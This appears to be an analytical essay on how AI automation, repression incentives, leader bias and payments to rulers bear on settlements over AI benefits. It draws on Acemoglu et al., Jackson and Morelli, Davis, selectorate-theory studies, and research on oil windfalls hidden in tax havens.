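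In one of the paper's numerical examples, owners do only slightly better under repression than under redistribution once nearly everything is automated. Redistribution would let them keep half of output, but the regime would have only a 62 percent chance of surviving each period, so they could expect 31 percent of output. Repression costs 65 percent of output and would leave them 35 percent, but the chance of a successful revolt would be only 5 percent, so they could expect 33 percent. Earlier, when there was less capital, redistribution was the better option for them.

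The main theorem describes what the state does in the long run as capital accumulates, assuming that no revolt succeeds. If the threat of revolt is strong, the state represses from the start. If it is moderate, the state begins with redistribution and later switches to repression. It redistributes permanently only if the threat is weak or repression is very expensive. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that once owners prefer repression at one level of capital, they also prefer it at every higher level. Letting firms invent new tasks for people doesn't change the point at which the state switches.

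An extension starts with a democracy in which workers are the majority and tax as heavily as they can. The owners can overthrow it and set up a repressive state. If repression costs 20 percent of output and leaves a 5 percent chance of revolt, the owners can expect to keep 76 percent of output in the long run (0.8 × 0.95). They would then back a coup against any democracy that taxed them more than 24 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues note that AI surveillance could make repression cheaper. If repression cost only 5 percent of output, the owners would tolerate taxes of just under 10 percent at most.

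### Assumptions that carry the result

The drift to repression follows rigorously from the assumptions, but it depends heavily on some of them. The most important is that repression takes the same share of output, and works equally well, however little workers earn. The justification is that a state needs trained and willing security forces whatever the level of automation. But people with almost nothing to lose might be harder to suppress, and if the cost of controlling them rose as fast as the cost of redistribution, the drift could stop.

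The formulas also make permanent redistribution quite unlikely. In the long run it takes half of output and still doesn't make the owners safe, so repression with a 5 percent risk of revolt is better for them unless it costs at least 47 percent of output. Few governments spend anywhere near that on police and soldiers. With more ordinary costs, every threat within the range that the paper analyses leads eventually to repression. (It sets aside threats so weak that redistribution could eliminate them completely.)

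The model also has no ruler. The state acts for the owners as a group, and the security forces cost money but never mutiny. A real dictator has to keep commanders in the winning coalition because they might refuse to fire on a crowd. Replacing them with machines that always obey would remove that check, so the model may understate how much AI would help a ruler to repress. The model also leaves out citizens who own capital. People with shares in AI companies would have less reason to start a revolt that confiscated capital, because they would have more to lose from it.

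The historical evidence is mixed. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Mexico, where the state repressed miners who feared for their jobs, and the United States, where the authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by compensating workers in new ways. They call for systematic research on how automation affects politics. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason democracy arose, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. If people gained rights mostly by being useful, they could lose those rights to automation even if they could still rebel.

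### Whether powerless citizens get anything

In *Automation and Repression*, by Acemoglu and colleagues, owners redistribute only to prevent a revolt, and they are most likely to keep doing so when the threat is weak. According to the intelligence curse argument, weak citizens get nothing. Both can be true because even a weak threat gives owners a reason to redistribute. In the paper's calculation with no risk of revolt, owners redistribute nothing.

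Extending their formulas to the very weak threats they set aside shows what happens in between. Suppose the economy is fully automated, so nobody earns a wage, and the owners can remove the risk of revolt by spending a certain share of output on citizens. Repression again uses 20 percent of output and leaves a 5 percent risk.

| Share of output needed to prevent revolt | Owners' share if they pay it | Owners' expected share if they repress | What citizens get |
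|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 76% | Nothing |
| 10% | 90% | 76% | 10% |
| 20% | 80% | 76% | 20% |
| 30% | 70% | 76% | Nothing |

Citizens do best when they are threatening enough to be worth paying but not so threatening that repression is cheaper. The most they can get here is 24 percent of output, the same as the highest tax owners would tolerate in a democracy. If AI cut the cost of repression to 5 percent of output, citizens could never get as much as 10 percent.

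A small share of a vast economy could still make people rich. If output grew a thousandfold, 5 percent of it would be 50 times everything the country produces today. But citizens' share might shrink as fast as the economy grew, either because comfortable people are less inclined to rebel or because rulers find ways to make rebellion hopeless. In the first case citizens might still live well, but in the second they would have to rely on the ruler's kindness.

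### How a ruler with less need of citizens would see a guaranteed share

A ruler who doesn't need citizens has less reason to share wealth at home, but might still share it with other countries. Small coalitions have reason to dislike a settlement if its benefits go to everyone. A ruler who could keep the proceeds wouldn't have that reason to dislike it.

Suppose a settlement would add 900 million to a country's total income, while victory would bring the ruler rents of 10 million. If citizens have no way to claim the 900 million, the ruler could keep just 2 percent of it, or 18 million, and still gain more than from certain victory. In this respect, the intelligence curse makes a guaranteed share more attractive to a selfish ruler, because it lets the ruler spend national wealth freely.

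Dominance would also become more attractive if the ruler could keep the growth that came with it. The choice would then resemble the one in Drexler's argument, where a single decision-maker compares a safe half of an enormous expansion with a risky attempt to get most of it. A ruler who needed almost nobody would not have to consider what supporters wanted, so the choice would depend on the ruler's chance of winning, attitude to risk and desire for supremacy.

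Such a ruler might also risk other people's lives more carelessly. Von Knebel cites research suggesting that democracies choose their wars more carefully because opponents can speak out and voters can punish failure. A ruler who owned nearly everything in the country would have much to lose in a war, so the ruler's political bias could be close to one if it counted only wealth. But nearly all the deaths would fall on other people, and the survivors would have little power to object.

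*Automation and Repression* contains no foreign rival, so it makes no direct prediction about a bid for dominance. A settlement and a victory would both increase the country's capital, which in the model favours repression, but bidding for dominance is riskier than settling. A ruler who still has reason to fear a revolt needs money every year for public services or security forces, and a failed bid could make both unaffordable. Fear of revolt is therefore a reason to accept the guaranteed share from a settlement.

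Every ruler still needs citizens. A government that signed a settlement with foreign rivals today might therefore promise its workers and soldiers a generous share of the proceeds. If AI later removed the need for them, the government could break that promise while keeping its agreement with the rivals, who would still have armed forces. The citizens might be protected only by a law that the ruler could repeal.

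## The view that a settlement can pay the ruler as well as the country

If rulers with small coalitions dislike settlements because the benefits go to everyone, negotiators could add benefits for the rulers themselves. Besides growth and cures, a settlement can include money for the treasury, contracts, or guarantees of a ruler's personal safety.

Research on why countries fight costly wars can help test whether such terms would work. War destroys wealth, so both sides could in principle do better by agreeing on a payment that reflected their chances of winning. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) works out when leaders would make such a deal and when their private interests would interfere.

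### When a leader wants war

In the model, a leader whose country has total wealth w decides whether to attack a rival with wealth r. The leader's country wins with probability p. War destroys a fraction C of each country's wealth whoever wins, and the winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth.

Suppose the leader controls a fraction a of the country's wealth and would receive a fraction a′ of any spoils. The leader's expected gain from war is a′ × p × G × r, and the expected loss is a × [C + (1 − p) × G] × w. The leader wants war if the gain is larger than the loss. Dividing both by a gives

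B × p × G × r > [C + (1 − p) × G] × w

where B = a′ / a is the leader's political bias. Only this ratio matters, not how much of the country the leader owns. It can also be below 1, for example if a leader expects to lose office after a defeat.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs each country 10 percent of its wealth, and the winner takes 50 percent of the loser's. For either country as a whole, the expected gain is 25 (a 50 percent chance of taking 50) and the expected loss is 35 (a certain 10, plus a 50 percent chance of losing 50), so an unbiased leader would stay at peace. A leader with a bias of 2 counts the gain as 50, which is more than 35, and wants to attack. Any bias above 1.4 is enough in this example.

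### What it takes to buy peace

Suppose only one of the two leaders is biased, with B = 2, and a treaty would reliably stop that leader from attacking after taking a payment. War would cost the rival 10 on average (35 minus 25), so the rival would pay at most 10 to avoid it.

Whether a payment of 10 is enough depends on how much of it the biased leader can capture. Jackson and Morelli assume that leaders capture payments at the same rate as spoils, so this leader would count each unit of the payment twice. To this leader, war is worth 50 − 35 = 15 more than peace, so a payment of 7.5 makes up the difference. But if the payment spreads through the country like ordinary income, the leader gets only the usual share and needs the full 15. The rival will pay 7.5 but not 15, so only the private form of payment buys peace.

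Jackson and Morelli say in a note that their results would still hold qualitatively if leaders captured payments at the ordinary rate. That is fair for their main point, that bias can cause wars that payments fail to prevent. But for someone drafting a settlement, the capture rate can determine whether a deal is possible. In the illustration, the leader needs 25 − 35/B in the private form and 25 × B − 35 in the public form.

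| Leader's bias | Payment needed if the leader captures it like spoils | Payment needed if it spreads like ordinary income | What a rival willing to pay 10 can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0 | 0 | Keep the peace without paying |
| 1.6 | 3.1 | 5 | Buy peace in either form |
| 1.8 | 5.6 | 10 | Buy peace in either form, but only just in the public one |
| 2 | 7.5 | 15 | Buy peace only in the private form |
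| 2.33 | 10 | 23.3 | Buy peace only in the private form, and only just |
| 3 | 13.3 | 40 | Nothing |
| 10 | 21.5 | 215 | Nothing |

When the leader's bias is above about 2.33, even the private form fails. But the price of the private form never exceeds 25, because even a leader who cares only about the spoils would accept a payment equal to the average spoils. The price of the public form has no such limit, and for a leader with a bias of 10 it is more than twice everything the rival owns.

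The general condition for a private payment to prevent a war that would otherwise happen is

C / G ≥ (1 − p) × (B × B′ − 1) / (1 + B × r/w)

where B′ is the bias of the rival's leader. If both leaders are unbiased, the right-hand side is zero and some payment always works. Jackson and Morelli offer this as an explanation of the democratic peace, on the assumption that democratic leaders tend to be less biased. But the two biases multiply, so a small one on the paying side can ruin a deal. If the rival's leader in the illustration had a bias of 1.2, that leader would pay only 5, and the other would still need 7.5. If both biases were above 1.4, both leaders would want war and neither would offer anything.

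Deals are easier to reach when war would be more destructive. If war destroyed 25 percent of each country's wealth instead of 10, an unbiased rival would pay up to 25, and a private payment could satisfy a leader with any bias at all, while a public payment would work only up to a bias of 3. So if Drexler is right that a conflict over AI could destroy much of what both sides hoped to gain, rivals would have more room to pay rulers off.

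### Paying the leader directly

Even in the private form, most of the money may go to other people. Suppose the biased leader owns 1 percent of the country and would receive 2 percent of the spoils. War's attraction to the leader personally is 1 percent of 15, or 0.15. Paying the leader 0.15 directly would be enough, and would cost the rival a fiftieth of the 7.5 it would otherwise have to give the country.

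Jackson and Morelli leave direct payments to rulers out of their main model but suggest them as a topic for further work. They expect such payments to make transfers more effective at preventing war without eliminating it, since some leaders would still be too biased. Their model has a single decision-maker, whereas a ruler with a coalition also has to keep its members' support. If the generals expected to gain captured industries and the settlement paid only the ruler, they might look for a new ruler, so the settlement would have to pay them too.

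Direct payments would also tempt leaders to make deals their countries don't need. Two leaders might each own 10 percent of their country's wealth and receive 20 percent of anything that comes in from abroad. If each country pays the other 10, each leader loses 1 and gains 2. The countries are as rich as before, but each leader has taken 1 from fellow citizens. Jackson and Morelli describe this as leaders looting each other's countries. They call the idea perhaps contrived but worth studying, because the incentive is strong.

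### When redistribution at home is enough

The form of the payment may not matter to a foreign payer if the ruler can change it afterwards. Davis's *War as a Redistributive Problem* models a government that can tax those who gain from peace and compensate those who would have gained from war.

One group initially receives everything the country gets from a war, and another receives everything the country gets from a peaceful deal. The government may care much more about the first group. Once the outcome is known, the government can tax either group and give the money to the other, but some of it may be lost to administrative costs, economic damage from taxes, or public anger.

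If nothing is lost when the government redistributes wealth, it always prefers peace, even if it cares 1,000 times more about the group that profits from war. War is risky and shrinks the total to be shared, so the government can do more for that group by accepting the deal, taxing the proceeds and passing the money on.

In one of Davis's numerical examples, a war would leave the country with 7 if it won and 1 if it lost, at even odds, while a peaceful deal would bring 6. The government gives the war group three times as much weight as the peace group. If no money were lost in the transfer, the government would pass 4.5 of the 6 to the war group, which is more than the average of 3 that the group would keep after a war. But only 30 percent of the money arrives, so the war group would get 1.35, and the government chooses war. Davis's formula puts the switching point at about 32 percent, so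 even this quite biased government would still choose peace if two-thirds of the money were lost.

If the government can easily tax the people who profit from war, it can use the money to compensate everyone else, which makes war more likely.

Davis applies the result to selectorate theory, which assumes that a leader can't tax the value of public goods and pass it to the coalition. If leaders could do this at no cost, dictators with tiny coalitions would have the same incentives about war as democratic leaders. This seriously challenges the view that small coalitions will reject a guaranteed share.

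But some AI benefits would be much easier to tax and pass on than others. A government can tax higher wages and profits, but it can't transfer a farmer's ten extra years of healthy life to a general. At most, it could tax what the farmer earns by working longer. So a settlement that mainly delivered medicine and cleaner air would leave a ruler with little to redistribute, even if citizens valued those benefits more than money.

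The ruler's supporters must also believe the compensation will come. They would be giving up a chance at spoils now for payments later, when the ruler might no longer need to make them. Davis notes a similar problem in theories where leaders go to war to stay in office. Supporters could promise to keep a leader who made peace, but they would have no reason to honour the promise afterwards.

Davis illustrates this with the American Revolution. British trade laws cost the colonies only about 0.6 percent of their income, while the war led to what may have been the worst income slump in American history. But the losses from the trade laws fell heavily on merchants and tobacco planters, who had unusual influence, and colonial governments had few taxes or spending programmes they could use to compensate them. Davis says the example is far from conclusive, and people also fought for reasons that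 no subsidy could have addressed.

The two models can be combined. In the illustration with a bias of 2, the rival's maximum payment of 10 is too small if the leader captures it at the ordinary rate, but it would be just enough at one and a half times that rate. The leader would therefore need only a moderate ability to steer public money.

### Forms of a national share

A guaranteed share could reach a country in several forms, and a ruler could divert some of them much more easily than others.

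| Form | How a ruler could divert it | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to the treasury | Spend the money on supporters or keep it as discretionary surplus | A legislature that controls the budget, and published accounts |
| Citizen dividends | Remove opponents from the list, or cut other benefits by the same amount | Equal payments into personal accounts, which people can check |
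| A wealth fund | Appoint loyal managers, invest in friends' firms, or spend the capital | Independent managers and a fixed rule for payouts |
| Access to AI services | Reserve the best models for the security services and loyal firms | Several providers that deal with users directly |

Treasury payments are the easiest to divert because the ruler can spend the money on anything. They come closest to Jackson and Morelli's assumption that a leader captures a payment in the same way as spoils.

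Dividends look much safer because if every adult is due $1,000 on the same day, millions of people will notice when it doesn't arrive. But the government can still gain indirectly if it cuts pensions by $1,000 and spends the savings on its friends. Citizens would find it hard to prove that the dividend had caused the cut. A foreign payer could ask for a ban on such cuts, but would then need a say over the whole budget.

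A wealth fund that must pay out a fixed percentage to every citizen is nearly a dividend, whereas one whose managers answer to the president is nearly a second treasury. Either kind also gives someone the right to vote the fund's shares, as the US government's existing stakes in companies do.

Access to AI services is harder to turn into personal luxuries, but a ruler might want it for other purposes. If the settlement provides a fixed amount of computing power, the ruler could give it to the police instead of the hospitals. The foreign provider may be able to see who is using the service and cut off misuse. That makes access an unreliable reward for the ruler, who could also be cut off.

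Whatever protects citizens from the ruler therefore also makes a settlement less attractive to the ruler. A mixed payment might protect citizens and still satisfy the ruler. In the illustration, the rival could put 5 into the treasury, where the leader captures it like spoils, and pay 5 in dividends. The leader would value this at 2 × 5 + 5 = 15, which is just enough. Half of the payment would then reach citizens in a form that was hard to divert, but the offer would be too small if the leader turned out to be slightly more biased than the rival had thought.

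### Public stakes in American AI firms

US politicians have begun to argue about the domestic version of this problem. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that leading AI companies pay a one-time 50 percent tax in stock into a public wealth fund. People in the industry who liked the general idea had stakes of 1 to 5 percent in mind, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked to meet Sanders and told him that he also wanted the public to own part of the AI companies, but not half. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public* that Sanders's team wanted 50 percent so that the public would have decision-making power. Trump took up the idea the same week, calling it almost "a partnership with the American public". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with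 Bernie it might be time* that Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

In July, the Financial Times reported a more specific plan, in which OpenAI was discussing giving the government a 5 percent stake. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company*, each leading American developer would give 5 percent of its equity to an investment vehicle modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests that state's oil wealth and pays dividends to residents. The Next Web (2026) calculates that OpenAI's part would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. Divided among roughly 340 million Americans, that is about $125 each, and the annual dividend would be far smaller.

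The talks were at a very early stage, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The shares might go into Trump accounts, which are savings accounts for children, or into some other vehicle for households. The choice matters a lot for diversion, because a president would find it hard to take back shares that families already owned and much easier to influence a central fund.

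Critics suspect that the companies are pursuing their own interests rather than shared prosperity. When the proposal became public, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. A stake would give the government a financial reason to allow a release that it might otherwise have held back. Axios quotes an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic who saw the offer as a "political move" to win favour with the administration. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the two companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

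Larger stakes would also give officials more control. With 50 percent of the votes, the public's representatives could overrule a company that behaved recklessly, but a president who controlled those representatives could also tell the company to favour his allies. Both parties have reason to think about this, since whichever builds the fund will eventually hand it to an opponent. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives, looking ahead to the 2028 election, are already considering how they would use government stakes in private companies.

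An elected leader can benefit from a public dividend by getting credit for it, without diverting any of the money. That makes a broad share more attractive to a leader with a large coalition than its dollar value alone would make it. But these American plans would not share anything with other countries, and a fund that held only American AI companies would give voters a financial reason to want those companies to beat their Chinese competitors.

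### Sharing between countries

In proposals for sharing AI benefits internationally, the United States is often the giver. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, a coalition of countries, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and try to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Members would receive benefits to compensate for the burden of the rules. Other proposals go further and would offer benefits to rivals such as China in return for not building the most dangerous systems.

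The possible benefits include money, infrastructure, medical technology, access to advanced models, military protection and a say in how AI is developed. Most would go to a country or its government, but at least one, a promise about how the United States would treat another country's party leaders, would be a strictly private good. Such a promise would cost the treasury nothing, and a ruler who feared being removed with foreign backing might value it more than a large payment.

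A provider that shares model access can limit it by offering older models, blocking dangerous requests, monitoring use, restricting the number of copies, or cutting off access at any time. Each limit makes the offer safer for the provider but less valuable to the recipient. Since open-weight models are only a few months behind the best public ones, access to a model from two generations ago might be worth almost nothing.

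A benefit that can be taken away is also a weak reason to give up a race. The payments that Jackson and Morelli describe prevent wars most reliably when the side that receives them can commit to peace. In an AI settlement, the giver must also commit to keep paying, because a country that had pulled far ahead might be able to stop without consequences. Rulers might therefore insist on money up front, assets held by a third party, or the ability to restart their paused AI programmes.

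If each ruler held shares in the other side's AI companies, each would have more to lose from attacking, because the shares would lose much of their value in a war. But a government can freeze foreign shareholdings on the first day of a conflict, so the shares would do more to deter an attack than to protect an investor if the host government wanted to break the deal.

### The price of enriching rulers

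The most obvious objection is moral, because a private payment rewards a ruler for being willing to risk other people's lives and may help the ruler stay in power. The people who might have gained from a dividend get less, and citizens of the paying country may refuse to fund a foreign dictator. Even someone who accepts the payment as a way to avoid a catastrophic war has to admit that it goes to such a ruler.

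Payments can also encourage the behaviour they reward. Jackson and Morelli consider what happens if countries can choose how biased their leaders are. In one example, the winner of a war takes 40 percent of the loser's wealth, and war again costs 10 percent. A country with an unbiased leader will pay 10 to a country whose leader has a bias of 3. Each country would therefore like to have a biased leader if the other has an unbiased one. If both choose a bias of 3, no payment can prevent war.

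When the stakes are uncertain, a country can choose a leader who is too biased. A leader with a bias of 3 wins a payment of 10 if the spoils are 40 percent, but starts a war if they are 60 percent. The spoils of AI dominance are much more uncertain than this range. Private payments might give citizens less reason to choose a biased leader, since citizens would receive less of the money, but would give the leader more reason to look dangerous.

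Enriching a ruler does have one advantage. It lowers the ruler's bias, which by definition falls as the ruler's share of the country's wealth rises. Suppose the leader in the first illustration owns 10 percent of the country's wealth and captures 20 percent of the 7.5 that arrives from abroad. The leader's share of the country rises to about 10.7 percent, so the bias falls from 2 to about 1.87. Jackson and Morelli describe the same effect in leaders who keep winning wars, who have more to lose as they come to own more of the country.

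This assumes that the bias comes from money. Jackson and Morelli use a′ to represent everything a leader might gain from victory, including glory and power, and acknowledge that a purely financial model can misrepresent such motives. If a leader's bias of 2 comes entirely from a desire for glory, we have no reason to expect that leader to capture twice the usual share of a payment, so the payment needed goes back up to 15. The rival could still try a direct bribe, but a ruler who can already afford everything may not want one.

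A settlement could offer such a ruler power instead, perhaps through a veto over dangerous AI projects, a larger role in international bodies, or more advanced chips. A shared veto would let each ruler block the other, which would help a ruler who fears domination but disappoint one who wants to dominate. Chips would be more useful to both kinds of ruler and would also improve the recipient's chances in a war.

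Jackson and Morelli show how paying off a rival can backfire when nobody can enforce the treaty. In their example, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War costs 10 percent, the winner takes 10 percent, and one country's leader has a bias of 4. The other country is willing to pay 10 to avoid war. If that payment raises the biased leader's chance of winning to 75 percent, the leader takes the money and attacks. A payment of 8 that leaves the odds almost even keeps the peace. For the same reason, a country trying to buy off a rival might be safer sending cash or medicine than a smaller amount of computing power, even if the rival's ruler would prefer the computing power.

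## What rulers have done with past windfalls

Before offering a foreign ruler cash, a negotiator would want to know what rulers have done with past windfalls. Some researchers have tested across countries whether governments that depend on more supporters provide more public goods. Others have traced where oil revenues went, since these closely resemble rents from AI.

### Measuring a coalition

Governments don't publish lists of the people whose support a leader needs to stay in power, so researchers estimate the size of this winning coalition, W, from a country's institutions. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) gave a country one point for each of four conditions: the regime is not military, the chief executive did not inherit the job or win it in a rigged and unopposed election, recruitment to the job is open, and political parties compete. Dividing the total by four gives a score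 between 0 and 1. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use the same score in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, along with a cruder one for the selectorate, which is 0 for a country without a legislature, 0.5 for an unelected legislature and 1 for an elected one.

Neither score is a count of people. A civilian one-party state whose top job is open in principle but never contested gets 0.5 for W, whether twenty people choose the leader or 2,000. W also has a correlation of about 0.8 with the usual measures of democracy, so if countries with high scores have better schools, the reason might be a free press or an independent judiciary and have little to do with how many supporters the leader has to reward.

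The book acknowledges this and tries to control for democracy, but still reports large effects. Moving from the smallest coalition to the largest was associated with a 20 to 40 percent reduction in adult illiteracy and nearly 13.5 more years of life expectancy.

### The control that did not control

*Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) identified a mistake in the statistical method of *The Logic of Political Survival*. The book controlled for democracy using only the part of each country's democracy level that its coalition and selectorate scores did not predict. A typical rich democracy has a large coalition and about as much democracy as its coalition score predicts, so this remainder is close to zero. The regression therefore attributes the country's good outcomes to its large coalition, even if other aspects of democracy produced them.

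Clarke and Stone proved that this procedure gives W the same estimated effect as leaving democracy out altogether. In data on government spending, they found that the coefficient on W was 7.76 both with and without the remainder.

Using democracy itself as the control changed many of the results. In the original analysis of 2,373 observations, the largest coalition was associated with government spending 2.3 percent of GDP higher than the smallest. In the corrected analysis, it was associated with spending 4.5 percent of GDP lower. Clarke and Stone redid 70 estimates from the book's two central chapters. Twenty-eight were no longer statistically significant, and another five were significant with the opposite sign. The original method had exaggerated 64 of the 70. The estimate for life expectancy was more than four times too large, which would reduce the 13.5 years to less than 3.4.

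A few results grew stronger, because the original method had understated the effects on trade, investment, the number of doctors and immunity to measles. But when Clarke and Stone tried a different measure of coalition size, only two results supported the theory, while ten contradicted it and 17 were insignificant.

The private defense of the book's method was that democracy is partly a result of coalition size. That is a reasonable worry. If leaders with large coalitions allow a free press because their supporters want one, then controlling for press freedom hides part of the coalition's effect. Clarke and Stone replied that an ordinary regression would usually handle this, and that where it wouldn't, using the remainder doesn't help.

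Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepting the criticism of the method but not the conclusion. They ran new tests that controlled for the parts of democracy that W leaves out. The predicted effect of coalition size was statistically significant for 28 of 31 public and private goods. For 25 of them, coalition size also explained more of the variation than the rest of democracy did.

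These results conflict less than they appear to, because they rest on different controls. Clarke and Stone controlled for an overall index of democracy, which overlaps with W, while Morrow and colleagues controlled only for what remained of democracy after removing W. Coalition size and democracy nearly always rise together, so the answer depends heavily on the few countries where they don't, and on a score with only five possible values. The political scientist Ryan Kennedy published a more general critique of the indicators in 2009.

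### A finer measure

*A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2022) replaced the old score with one from V-Dem, a project that asks country experts to rate political institutions. The new score, which can take thousands of values, combines the independence of election officials and opposition parties, the barriers to forming a party, and whether succession is closed, for instance because power passes within a family, an army or a single party. In tests on 30 measures of government policy, it generally did better than eight standard measures of regime type. It also did better among non-democracies alone, which matters more here because the disputed prediction is about how rulers with small coalitions behave.

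*Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, is the largest recent test using this score, covering 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. Its main regressions use 6,929 observations, each for one country in one year, and track how policy changes within a country over time. The table applies the published coefficients to three changes, with every outcome on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change | Equal access to public services | Private goods as a share of private and public goods | Freedom of assembly |
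|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition score rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | +0.09 | −0.04 | +0.27 |
| Leader's time in office rises from 1 year to 10 | −0.03 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Resource rents rise by 30 percent of GDP | −0.03 | +0.03 | No clear effect |

As selectorate theory would suggest, larger coalitions go with broader services and a smaller share of private goods, while long tenure and resource wealth go with narrower services and a larger private share. But the effects on services are modest. The change in coalition size accounts for a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations in access to public services and about 0.25 in the private share.

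The effect on freedom of assembly is much larger but less informative. A country whose opposition parties and election officials are independent will almost always let people hold rallies, so the new coalition score partly measures freedom of assembly itself. This overlap matters for the paper's headline result, that a larger coalition raises "total rewards" by about one standard deviation, because freedom of assembly accounts for roughly four-fifths of that increase.

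The measure of public services records whether people get the same access regardless of their politics, so a country could score well by giving everyone very little. It is still a better guide to whether rulers exclude their opponents than spending figures, in which a school and an inflated building contract can look the same. Another problem is that V-Dem's experts rate both the institutions and many of the outcomes, so an expert who dislikes a government might mark it down on both.

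Other researchers have tried to identify the groups behind each regime directly. A V-Dem policy brief summarises their argument that both the diversity and the number of a regime's supporters affect its survival. That could matter for AI, because a coalition of generals, bankers and engineers might disagree about a settlement in a way that a coalition of only generals would not.

### Oil money in secret accounts

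Sani Abacha, who ruled Nigeria from 1993 to 1998, embezzled between $2 billion and $4 billion and hid it in at least twelve jurisdictions. In *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth*, Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues tested how typical he was. They used confidential quarterly data from 1977 to 2010 on bank deposits in 17 *havens*, places such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands that specialise in secrecy.

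A ruler can decide how much oil to pump but usually can't set the world price, so the extra income from a price jump is close to a true windfall. Andersen and colleagues compared how deposits in tax havens from oil-rich and oil-poor countries with similar political systems changed when the oil price changed.

Andersen and colleagues found that a doubling of the oil price raised oil-rich autocracies' deposits in tax havens by 22 percent, or almost 1.5 percent of GDP. It also raised those countries' GDP by about 10 percent, so about 15 percent of the windfall ended up in secret accounts. They found no such effect in oil-rich countries that were not autocracies.

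Several details suggest that most of this money belonged to people in power, although households and companies also move money abroad when times are good. Oil-rich autocracies kept 7 percent of GDP in havens, compared with 1.8 percent for other oil-rich countries, while the two groups kept almost the same amount in ordinary foreign banks (6.2 and 6.1 percent). Deposits from autocracies also started rising a few quarters before elections, especially if the country had a lot of oil, perhaps because somebody feared losing access to the money. Higher prices for farm products and other commodities that governments don't usually control had no similar effect.

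The true share could be well above 15 percent. The data leave out shares and bonds, which make up most of the wealth in havens, and the main analysis leaves out accounts held through shell companies in other havens. Some money also never reaches the producing country. The French company Elf paid political leaders in Gabon, Angola, Cameroon and Congo-Brazzaville 20 to 60 cents for each barrel it produced there.

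The deposits don't show whether the money was the ruler's discretionary surplus or payment to supporters for their loyalty. They also don't show what happened to the other 85 percent, which could have paid for hospitals, palaces or police.

Money that stays in the country can also fail to reach the public, including in democracies. Andersen and colleagues cite studies in which leaders favoured their home regions or districts that shared their ethnicity. In 2013 the economists Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels published a study of Brazilian municipalities, some of which receive large oil revenues because of where the oil lies. Oil-rich municipalities reported spending much more on public services, but services and living conditions improved less than that spending should have bought, if at all. Andersen and colleagues treat the study as evidence of patronage and vote buying. Brazilian mayors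 have to win competitive elections, so a large coalition may keep oil money out of Switzerland without ensuring that it reaches the public.

### Easy money and survival in office

A ruler offered a guaranteed share would also want to know whether the money would help them stay in power. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use the term *free resources* for revenue that needs little work from citizens, such as oil income and foreign aid. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, they estimate how these resources affect a leader's risk of losing office.

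For a leader with a small coalition, extra non-tax revenue worth 10 percent of GDP cuts the risk by about half, and oil exports worth 10 percent of GDP cut it by about 20 percent. For leaders with large coalitions, free resources make no detectable difference. The oil result stops being statistically significant when the analysis also includes aid.

These estimates also imply, though Bueno de Mesquita and Smith don't discuss it, that a guaranteed windfall reduces a small-coalition ruler's risk more than an even chance of one twice as large. In their statistical model, each further 10 percent of GDP in non-tax revenue cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. A guaranteed 20 percent would therefore leave the ruler with a quarter of the original risk, while an even chance of 40 percent or nothing would leave an average of 53 percent of it. No prize would be big enough to make an even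 gamble better than the guaranteed 20 percent, because the chance of getting nothing alone contributes half the original risk to the average.

With the weaker estimate for oil, the guaranteed 20 percent would leave 64 percent of the original risk, and a ruler would prefer the even gamble if victory brought more than about 57 percent of GDP. So a ruler who mainly wants to stay in office might have good reason to take the sure money unless victory would bring much more. The repeated halving is an assumption of the model rather than a finding from the data, and few countries have had windfalls this large.

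Growth also helps small-coalition leaders stay in power. Each extra percentage point reduces their risk of losing office by about 4 percent, but has no discernible effect for leaders with the largest coalitions. A settlement that made the whole country richer might therefore protect a dictator more than a president, even if the dictator couldn't divert any of the gains.

Citizens might gain little from the ruler's security. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that a ruler who fears a revolt can placate people with better services or restrict *coordination goods*, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, which help people organise. The choice, they argue, depends partly on where the government gets its revenue. Restricting coordination goods also hurts business, because traders and workers need to communicate too. That damage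 reduces the revenue of a ruler who relies on taxes but has little effect on one who relies on oil.

### Whether oil makes rulers worse

Countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways, so comparing the two groups can't show what oil itself did. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed individual countries over long periods, often starting before they produced any oil. They found little sign that growing reliance on oil and minerals had made countries more authoritarian. Many of the worst-governed oil states were badly governed before anyone found oil there.

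Michael Ross, who had done much to popularise the idea of a political resource curse, and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that studying such a long period had obscured a change in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised their oil industries and began collecting the money themselves. Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder democracy after that change, even in Haber and Menaldo's data.

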